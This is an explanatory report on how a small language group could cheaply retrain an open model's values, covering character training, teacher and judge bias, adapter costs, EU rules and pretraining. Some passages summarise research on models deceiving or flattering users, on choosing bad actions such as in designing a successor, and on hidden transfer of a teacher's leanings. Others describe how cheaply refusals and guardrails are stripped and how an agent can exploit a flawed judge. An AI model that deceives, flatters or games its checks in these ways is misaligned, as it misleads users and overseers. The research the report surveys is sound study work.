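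They then needed questions that would bring out the character. They wrote five by hand for each statement and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write 45 more similar ones, which made about 500 for each character. They also added LIMA, a public collection of general questions.

A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered every question. Its instructions contained the ten statements and told it to act on them without mentioning them. The model in training, called the student, answered the same questions without those instructions. Each pair of answers became an example for preference optimization, with the teacher's answer marked as better. The examples did not include the teacher's instructions, so the student learned to act on the statements without being told to.

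The association's statement about everyday use might lead to this example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A caretaker wants a notice saying that the water will be off on Thursday morning |
| Student's answer (worse) | A clear notice in the majority language only |
| Teacher's answer (better) | The same notice in both languages, with an offer to shorten it to one |
| Correction by a member | The teacher has borrowed its word for "tap" from a related language, so she replaces it |

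The question doesn't mention language, so training on it and others like it might change the assistant's disposition as well as its stance. The school open day would also have made a good question, but the association is saving that for its tests.

In the last step, the student wrote its own training material. Maiya and colleagues gave it its ten statements again and had it answer ten requests 1,000 times each. The requests included one for a letter to an earlier version of itself and one for an encyclopedia-style biography. They also had it hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. They then trained the student to imitate these 12,000 transcripts, aiming to fill in details that the ten statements leave out. Preference training used about 6 million tokens per character, and this last step used about 8 million.

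### How well the recipe worked

Maiya and colleagues looked at what the models chose rather than how they described themselves. They gave a model two traits, such as "blunt" and "gentle", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed. After 25,000 choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how often each won, using the rating system from chess.

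Before training, the trait rankings of the three models, each from a different company, had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order. After training on the "loving" character, the average rose to 0.87. The training also lowered the ranking of opposite traits, such as arrogance, that do not appear in the ten statements.

The characters were fairly hard to dislodge. The researchers added lines such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 questions and had a separate program guess from each answer which of the 11 characters had written it. The trained models stayed recognizable more often than models that had only been given the statements as instructions. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model had to continue. A score of 1 here means that the program always identified the right character:

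| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs and self-written transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

These are strong results for such a cheap method, but they concern character more than values. Only three of the 11 characters ("loving", "flourishing" and a deliberately malicious one) bear directly on ethics. The others include "sarcastic" and "poetic", which a program can detect from the wording alone. According to the paper, the training changes manner more than content. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. The association wants different content, a notice in two languages.

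*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained models on answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, then examined their internal representations for signs that they treated her beliefs as true. After training on about 7,000 examples, Llama shifted partly toward representing them as true, while Qwen shifted slightly away.

Maiya and colleagues also report almost no loss of ability except with the malicious character. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the "loving" character. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their robustness tests were in English. They also say that human raters should check their judge model's verdicts.

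Dhoot and colleagues later tried a related method on models of up to 31 billion parameters. Two Gemma models learned to be cautious with money almost as well as if the written statements were in the prompt. Two Qwen models improved much less on the main tests. A group could therefore follow the method correctly and still fail because of the base model it chose.

### The teacher's own values

The ten statements are the group's own, but someone else's model writes the thousands of answers used to train them into the group's model. In *Open Character Training*, GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers and also served as the judge. This makes the rise from 0.44 to 0.87 harder to interpret, because the three models learned from the same teacher as well as the same ten statements, and the experiment can't separate the two influences.

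Large developers can avoid this dependence. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a laboratory will often train a large model that it never releases and use it to teach its smaller ones. The association has to use another developer's model as the teacher.

A teacher model's influence is sometimes easy to see, as when refusals passed GPT-3.5's caution on to Llama. Two studies from October 2026 show that a student model can also pick up its teacher's leanings from answers that have nothing to do with values.

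Liu, Xu and colleagues trained pairs of teacher models to side with opposite groups, divided by party, education or religion. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions at a time from standard tests, including school mathematics, and the researchers trained smaller student models on the answers. The students leaned toward their own teacher's group in every combination tested, including when teacher and student came from different companies. The lean was weakest in the Qwen student.

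Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made one version of a Qwen model more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another version less willing. Both answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They then put the students in the role of a manager who has to choose between reaching a target and avoiding harm to people. The share of cases in which the student avoided harm was:

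| Student | Taught by the harm-avoiding version | Taught by the harm-accepting version | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |

Having a third model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference. Leaving out the roughly 2% of word pieces on which the two teachers would have chosen differently reduced the difference by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. A small group can't easily do this, because it requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite leaning.

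These gaps are probably larger than anything the association would see. Both teams built their teachers to differ sharply, and with teachers based on a Mistral model the effect was weaker and hardly appeared in Granite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that hidden transfer comes from training with adapters, the small sets of added weights that make retraining cheap. A group with $25,000 would almost certainly use an adapter, so it could still face this problem.

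There is less evidence on ordinary teachers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models trained on a reasoning model's answers agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 4.9% for the usual versions. But they leaked less private information, so a teacher's influence isn't always bad. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the change came from the teacher's values and how much from the training itself.

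A group can avoid an outside teacher by using its base model as its own teacher, as Dhoot and colleagues did. They gave a frozen copy of each model the written statements and trained a second copy to match it. This keeps out a third company's values, although the base developer's remain. The method works only if the base model can already follow the statements when given them, which is doubtful for a language it was barely trained on.

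### The judge's taste

A judge model can bring in values even if it never writes an answer, because its scores determine which answers count as better. Tang and Yen found that their effect was smaller but still present when the teacher only scored the student's answers. Swiss researchers who wrote a charter for a national model also used a judge model to score answers against the charter.

Language models used as judges tend to favor models trained on their own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 questions, trained two smaller models on each set of answers, and had the original three judge the resulting "students" against each other. If GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers that student in 40%, the average is 50%, and the bias is 20% because GPT-4o's figure is a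 fifth above the average. The researchers averaged this bias over both judges' students. Between GPT-4o and Gemini it was 24% for one of the smaller models and 28% for the other, while between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The bias was larger on subjective questions, which are the kind a group retraining a model's values has to ask.

One result in *Open Character Training* is open to this objection. GLM judged the trained Llama's answers more coherent than the merely instructed Llama's 89% of the time, but the trained Llama had learned from answers GLM wrote. The full recipe also beat preference pairs alone 77% of the time, and that comparison is safer because both models had learned from GLM.

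A judge from a different company than the teacher should reduce the problem, but it will have cultural leanings of its own. *Jury Duty* (2026), which studied judges of images and text, warns that such a leaning passes into the next model when developers train on the scores. Neither telling the judge to take on a cultural persona nor showing it examples of local people's judgments removed the leaning. An instruction to "judge as a speaker of the language would" is therefore no substitute for having two members spend an afternoon judging answers.

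### Who may use the answers

Licenses also restrict this borrowing. Companies that sell access to closed models have commonly forbidden customers to train competing models on the output, so the association should read the terms before it picks a teacher model. A lawyer would have to judge whether an assistant for 5,000 people competes with ChatGPT, and the budget doesn't cover legal advice.

Open models and datasets can carry conditions as well. Llama 3.3 wrote most of the questions in *Open Character Training*, and Meta's license for it requires anyone who trains a model on its output and distributes the result to begin the new model's name with "Llama". *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used the Alpaca dataset, whose license allows only non-commercial use. According to the paper's code release, that restriction passes to all weights derived from the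 data. If the association had started with Alpaca, it might not be able to charge a local newspaper for using its assistant.

### When the language has little text

Almost every step of the recipe relies on resources that exist in English but may not exist in a small language. The general questions, the users' messages and the test prompts all came from public collections. The association would have to translate them or write its own, and a translated question about American tax returns would teach the assistant little about the lives of the association's members.

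The teacher model is a bigger difficulty. A model trained on only a few hundred pages in a language will make mistakes in it, borrow words from larger related languages and invent others. A teacher's answers in English can usually be used for training unchanged, but a speaker has to check its answers in the minority language first, or the student will learn the mistakes along with the values. The self-written transcripts make this worse because the student, usually the weaker writer, trains on its own errors.

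The computing cost also rises, though not by much in dollars. Models divide text into tokens according to what was common in their training data, so a frequent English word may be one token while a word in a small language takes four or five. If the association needs three times the 14 million tokens in *Open Character Training*, at an assumed $10 per million, its bill would rise from $140 to $420.

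Checking the text takes far more work. If half of the preference data is rejected answers that nobody needs to correct, about 11 million tokens remain, or roughly 8 million English words. One person reading 200 words a minute would need almost 700 hours, or four months of full-time work, just to read them. The ministry could assign ten people to the job, but the association can't unless a great many members volunteer.

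The association could do less by checking only the teacher's answers to the 500 questions about its own statements. At six minutes each, that would take 50 hours. At 150 words an answer, it would still have to check 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. It could also leave out the self-written transcripts or produce them in the majority language. Without them, the model would lose some of the firmness they gave the English models. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether a character learned in one language holds in another.

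## Running the training: compute, memory, skill and the legal threshold

Suppose the association has its training examples, which are the questions, the teacher model's corrected answers and some self-written transcripts. *Open Character Training* used about 14 million tokens for each character, so 20 million leaves some margin. The association also needs a base, the existing open model it will train. A base with 8 billion parameters, like the Llama model in that experiment, is a sensible size for a small group. Training is the cheapest step, but it is easy to do badly.

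### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning, like pretraining, adjusts weights to reduce the error in the model's predictions. Full fine-tuning can change all 8 billion weights, while an adapter leaves them fixed and adds a small correction.

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each such matrix $W$, LoRA uses a corrected version:

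$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The engineer chooses $r$, the rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of what $W$ holds. Training changes only the numbers in $B$ and $A$. Every number in $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training as its developer released it, and deleting the adapter restores the original.

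Adapters are small enough that one server can keep several in memory alongside a single copy of the model. The association could settle its spelling dispute by training one adapter that defaults to the school spelling and another that defaults to the grandparents'.

### What the computing costs

A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at six times the parameters times the tokens. Running a token through the model takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Tracing the error back through the model takes two more, and working out the change to each weight takes the last two. For the association's run:

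$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{7}) = 9.6 \times 10^{17} \approx 10^{18}$$

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the usual precision. Training software never reaches that peak. At 40% efficiency, the run takes 40 minutes and costs about $1.35 at $2 an hour. Preference optimization needs an extra pass through a frozen copy of the model, which adds perhaps a third to the computation. Training an adapter saves about as much, because the original weights don't change and most of the last two of the six operations disappear. The remaining four or so are consistent with the figure of about 67% in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of the company's training software.

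Measured costs are higher than this, but not by enough to matter. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 40,000 small adapters to teach models to describe how retraining had changed them. They also assumed that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, about the market rate in December 2025. Training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 270 questions and answers took 42 seconds and cost 2.4 cents. Training one for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 short news stories took 3.7 seconds and cost 0.2 cents.

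The news stories allow a rough check of the formula. They came to about 22,600 tokens per adapter, which should have taken just under a second at 40% efficiency. Training actually took four times as long, so the chip was working at about 10% of its maximum. At that rate the association's run would take 1.8 hours and cost less than $4. If its language needs three times as many tokens as English, and the dataset grows to 42 million tokens, the run would still cost less than $8.

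Goel and colleagues spent far more on generating news stories than on training with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote about 200 million tokens for $120, or 1.4 cents for each of the 8,860 sets of stories. Training one adapter on a set cost less than a sixth of that. The difference is even wider for the association. It might spend $420 on text in its language from a teacher model, and its members would then have to read and correct much of it.

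### Why a larger model needs so many chips

A chip that trains a model has to hold much more than the weights. In a common setup, each parameter takes up 16 bytes of memory:

| What the chip stores | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| The weight, at 16-bit precision | 2 |
| The direction in which to adjust it | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Two running averages of past adjustments | 8 |

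Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 128 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training an adapter takes only 2 bytes for each original weight, plus a little for the adapter itself, for a total of about 16 gigabytes. That fits easily on one H100.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, one of the largest open-weight models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning takes 44.8 terabytes of memory, or 560 chips. Storing the intermediate results of the calculation would require more chips, but engineers can reduce the number by moving some of the data to ordinary computer memory, which slows training.

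Training an adapter for Kimi K3 still takes 5.6 terabytes of memory, or 70 chips, just to hold the original weights at 16 bits. That is the requirement if the engineer first expands the weights from the compressed 4-bit form that Moonshot publishes, which takes up about 1.4 terabytes. With software that can train an adapter on top of the compressed weights, about 20 chips might be enough.

The arithmetic grows much less than the memory because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 104 billion of its parameters on any one token. Full fine-tuning on 20 million tokens would take a single H100 about nine hours and cost $18, if one H100 could hold the model. Since it can't, a group has to rent 560 connected chips, which would finish the job in about a minute if they shared the work perfectly. Setting up and fixing mistakes takes much longer. Renting 560 chips for a day costs $26,880,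 which is more than the association's whole budget, and renting 70 costs $3,360. The ministry can use the supercomputer it already has.

### Renting the training

Some companies now run the training for customers on their own chips. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched a service called Tinker in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The customer's engineer writes a training program on an ordinary computer, which sends the company's chips short commands such as "process these examples" or "update the adapter". According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, the service trains adapters and lets users download them.

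The price depends on the number of tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed these models among others in November 2026. The chip counts are bare minimums, calculated as for Kimi K3:

| Base | Parameters (working on each token) | Chips for full fine-tuning | Chips for an adapter | Price of 20 million training tokens on Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | 2 | 1 | $8.80 |
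| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | 6 | 1 | $82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion (5 billion) | 24 | 3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 560 | 70 | $640 |

Training the smallest model costs more on Tinker than on a rented chip, though the engineer doesn't have to set up the chip. Training the largest costs far less on Tinker, because customers pay for tokens rather than for the 70 chips that hold the model. Tinker's price depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B costs less to train than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size.

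The association can afford the $640 it takes to train an adapter for one of the strongest open models in the world. The ministry's supercomputer gives it hardly any advantage in this step. That is a real change from a few years ago, and Widder and colleagues don't allow for it in their objection about computing power. But the association would still need computing power to run a model of that size afterwards.

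Renting also gives a company some control over what the association can do. Thinking Machines decides which models Tinker offers, and on June 12, 2026 it retired all six Llama models, including the 8-billion-parameter one. Anyone with a copy of those weights can still train them elsewhere. But an adapter works only with the model it was made for, so a group training a Llama model would have had to start again with a different base model to continue on Tinker that summer.

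### When an adapter is enough

Tinker trains only adapters, so its customers need to know whether adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes experiments with Llama and Qwen models on public datasets of instructions and reasoning. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each setting. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and performed equally well by the end of training.

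Learning slowed when the dataset was too large for the adapter. Baseten (2025) found the same in a test on writing up medical consultations. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind by then. Thinking Machines and Baseten both sell services to people who train models, so neither is neutral, but the method is public and the Hugging Face guide gives instructions for repeating the Thinking Machines experiments.

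The association's dataset is well within these limits. If the model learned roughly one bit from each of the dataset's 20 million tokens, which is only a guess, the adapter would have to store 20 million bits. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 44 million trainable parameters.

Training in which a judge model scores whole answers can use an even smaller adapter. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a model attempted about 10,000 math problems 32 times each and received only a right-or-wrong score for each attempt. Those scores contain at most 320,000 bits of information, while even a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million adjustable numbers. In these experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning.

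The supervised experiments measured how well the models predicted the dataset's text, so they don't show whether a value learned through an adapter carries over to a situation such as a school open day. Adapters also do worse when the training resembles pretraining, with very large amounts of text. An adapter is probably adequate for changing how an assistant treats a language it already writes, but less suitable for teaching it that language.

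### What the engineer has to know

Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with adapters only after getting several details right. The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. An engineer who copies the rate from a guide to full fine-tuning will therefore make adjustments about a tenth of the right size, and may conclude that the model can't learn the association's values. Adapters also did worse when they corrected only the model's attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, even though the original LoRA paper recommended this. Processing many examples at once hurt adapters more than it hurt full fine-tuning.

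Training can also seem to have worked when it has done serious damage. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters for Qwen models on tasks such as simplifying a text or writing an empathetic reply. The most obvious training method could badly degrade the models' general abilities, even with a very small dataset, few training steps and adapters less than 0.5% of the model's size. The researchers suspect that people who fine-tune models rarely test general ability afterwards.

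Their remedy has two parts. One is to mix ordinary web text into the training examples, as a stand-in for the unpublished pretraining data. The other is a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the new examples} + \beta \times \text{distance from the original's predictions}$$

Together these nearly eliminated the damage without making the new task harder to learn. Adding one passage of web text for every training example roughly doubles the compute, so the association's run on Tinker would cost about $17.60 instead of $8.80. An engineer who knew about the problem would pay the extra $8.80.

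The engineer also has to choose $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. The model loses abilities if $\beta$ is too low, and keeps its old values along with everything else if it is too high. No formula gives the right $\beta$ for a new dataset, so engineers usually try several. Testing every combination of five learning rates, four penalty strengths and three versions of the dataset takes 60 runs, which would cost $528 on Tinker.

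Choosing among the 60 resulting models takes the most work. Once the questions are written, the association needs about 25 hours to test one model's stance, its answers in unfamiliar cases and under pressure, and any side effects of the training. Testing all 60 would take 1,500 hours, so the engineer would use a judge model to pick three and have members test only those, which takes 75 hours.

Some failures also need diagnosis. If the trained assistant still writes the caretaker's notice only in the majority language, the learning rate may have been too low, the base model may hardly know the minority language, or the training program may have marked the start of each answer incorrectly for that model. The notice would look the same in each case. An experienced person would probably check the marking first, because that takes five minutes, whereas a beginner might spend a month writing new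 examples. At an assumed $50 an hour, 200 hours of the engineer's time would cost $10,000, nearly 19 times as much as the 60 runs.

### Leaving the work to AI agents

AI agents can now do much of what that engineer does. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents do alignment research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

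This is very relevant to the association, which would also be changing the conduct of a small open model. The agents also found methods that experts had not proposed. A group may not need a closed model for such help. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can post-train small models on its own, and Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 36.6 on it, compared with 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28.4 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5.

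But the failures in Chen and colleagues' study were "well-characterized", in the words of its title. Each had a measurement that showed whether an attempt had helped. The association has such a measurement for only part of its task, the share of answers that support using the language, and it works only if the judge model reads the language well. If the judge mistakes words from a related language for correct ones, an agent that tries 60 versions will tend to choose the one that benefits most from this mistake. That version would score well, but the association's members would find it slightly foreign.

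Members therefore still have to mark answers themselves, and agents can't replace the speakers who know what a good answer sounds like. Members should also keep the 40 everyday requests away from the agent, just as they keep them out of the training data. With those precautions, an agent could probably choose the settings, carry out the 60 runs and do most of the diagnosis. A person with little experience of training models could then manage a project that needed a specialist two years ago. The ministry can use the same agents, but it gains less because it already employs the specialists.

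### The European threshold

If the association operates in the European Union, its engineer may worry that retraining a model brings the legal duties of a company like Meta. The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act mentions fine-tuning by others but doesn't specify when it makes someone a provider.

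Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models). The guidelines use computing power as an indication of such a change. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

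The association is nowhere near this. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is:

$$\frac{6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13})}{3} = 2.4 \times 10^{23}$$

The association's run, rounded up to $10^{18}$ operations, is about 240,000 times below the threshold. Full fine-tuning uses the same number of parameters as the original training, so the comparison depends on the number of tokens. To reach the threshold, the association would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost well over $300,000 at $2 an hour. All 60 of its trial runs together would still be about 4,000 times below the threshold.

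If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original is a model with systemic risk. The association's run used about 1/35,000 of the lower threshold.

The one-third rule still stood in late 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the figure and calls cases above it exceptional. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act's July 2026 amendment, describes new deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, but no change to the rule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. It expects more modifiers to cross the threshold as they use more computing power, and it may change its approach.

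A modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification, and would need a copyright policy and a content summary only for the data used in it. Below the threshold, the association still has duties as the operator of a chatbot. For example, Mayer Brown notes that providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

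This is a sensible arrangement for a small group, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's values have changed. A few dollars' worth of training can reverse a model's stance on a subject, and people who strip a model's guardrails also stay far below the threshold. The European Commission doesn't mention values among the changes that matter. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that removing the guardrails of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. That argument would be much harder to make about an assistant that writes notices in two languages.

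## Going deeper: pretraining and models built from scratch

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, 750,000 times the association's 20 million. Cheap retraining leaves in place most of what the model learned from those 15 trillion tokens, and some researchers think the model also tends to revert toward that earlier learning.

### Whether models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a large dataset and a small one, and somebody then trains it on a little extra data. It gets worse at compressing both, and the damage is inversely proportional to their size:

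$$\frac{\text{damage to the small dataset}}{\text{damage to the large dataset}} \sim \frac{\text{size of the large dataset}}{\text{size of the small dataset}}$$

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. For the association, the ratio on the right is 750,000. If the formula held exactly, a later round of training on event bookings would damage the association's values vastly more than it would damage anything the model learned in pretraining. But the derivation assumes a particular distribution of content within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues say still needs empirical study, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

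They also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, saved three copies along the way and had each copy answer new questions. Then they trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers produced a lower error in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a clear margin (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes by almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier copies' answers may also just have been easier to predict, which would lower the error without any pull toward pretraining.

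The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most examples of good behavior behaved best before the second round of training, but they got worse fastest during it and ended up worse than the others. The decline was steep at first, then leveled off. In a comparison of Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the pattern was stronger in larger models. It was also stronger in models with more pretraining.

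This suggests that the association can't protect its values simply by writing ten times as many examples. But it faces a milder situation than the one in the experiment, because nobody plans to train the assistant to disparage the language. If elasticity makes post-training shallow, Meta's original post-training is shallow too, which may partly explain why outsiders can remove a model's refusals so cheaply.

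### What a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems in the pretraining data shapes how a model later behaves as an AI assistant. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added machine-written documents about AI, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the training data. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

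The test put the model in a situation such as designing its own successor, and offered a good and a bad action. The researchers had generated documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and held back another 1,503 questions to see whether any effect carried over. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
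|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. These results are therefore rather weak evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models worse. There is much stronger evidence that good examples help, since 9% and 6% are far below 50% and the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

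All the models then had the same post-training on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

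For a group that can't afford pretraining, the most useful result is that training a finished base model on documents about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well as including them throughout pretraining. The researchers trained the base model on another billion tokens, half of them from such documents. After post-training, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, which had seen eleven times as many tokens of them. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the spring formula, in which only the amount of data matters. Timing seems to matter too, and perhaps also that the documents were ordinary text rather than answers to imitate.

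The late training was also cheap. A full run took about 20,000 hours on one H100, so a billion tokens took about 36 hours and cost about $73 at $2 an hour. At the price Goel and colleagues paid for their news stories, the half billion tokens of documents would cost about $300. The association could commission stories in which an assistant routinely helps a clinic, a school and a plumber in two languages.

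One reason for caution is that adding the documents lowered the models' average score on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long conversation. The documents also did not prevent a known problem in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. OpenAI's March 2026 study of similar training found weaker effects the less a test resembled the stories, so the association's tests would have to include requests quite unlike the stories.

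### Knowledge that is missing

A developer can also keep a model from learning about a subject by filtering its pretraining data. Tice and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which strict filtering left models deeply ignorant of particular technical subjects. Everyone who downloads the weights of such a model gets a model with the same gap in its knowledge.

Restoring a model's missing knowledge requires different training from changing its attitude. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock has usually learned how, and a few hundred examples can train it to answer. If its training data had contained nothing about locks, those examples would only train it to answer confidently. Someone would also have to train it on the facts, with enough text and enough different wordings for it to use them in new situations.

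A model with a gap in a technical subject may be able to work out part of what it hasn't read from related subjects. This is harder with a small language. A model can't work out the local word for "tap" from grammar and general intelligence if the word isn't in its training data, and the word can be missing without anyone at Meta or Alibaba having decided to leave it out. The association might train an assistant that is eager to write the caretaker's notice in both languages but is only able to write it in one.

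### Why Switzerland started from nothing

A country can avoid inheriting such gaps by choosing the pretraining data itself. Switzerland did this with Apertus, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built with the national supercomputing center, CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, give two main reasons. The first is that most open models come without their training data, and some were allegedly trained on material without its owners' permission. The second is that most cover few languages. Retraining Llama would not have fixed either problem, because the Swiss team would have inherited text it couldn't inspect or remove.

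"Apertus: Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments" describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The developers excluded websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, and applied the blocks in place in January 2025 to copies collected in earlier years. They also filtered out toxic text before pretraining, partly because anyone with the weights can undo protections added afterward.

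The training ran on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The 70-billion-parameter model used up to 4,096 of them at a time and needed about $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run at around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. At the same $2 an hour, that would cost $12 million. They estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to 8.8 million chip-hours or almost $18 million.

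Neither figure includes salaries, and the paper credits about 100 people. Some of them dealt with problems that money for chips doesn't solve. A fault in the chips' driver software slowed training unpredictably, and another in the operating system crashed whole machines until engineers patched it.

The team published nearly everything a typical open-weight release leaves out, including the training code, saved copies of the model from different stages, the post-training examples and the scripts for rebuilding the pretraining data. The license allows commercial use. In EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, project leader Martin Jaggi calls the model a "blueprint" for trustworthy, sovereign and inclusive AI.

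Choosing the data gave Switzerland a model it can account for, but Apertus was less impressive as an assistant. On a set of tests that the team hadn't used during development, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 51.4%, against 65.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size. More surprisingly, it also scored lower on the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, 67.2% to 74.3%. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reported that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness.

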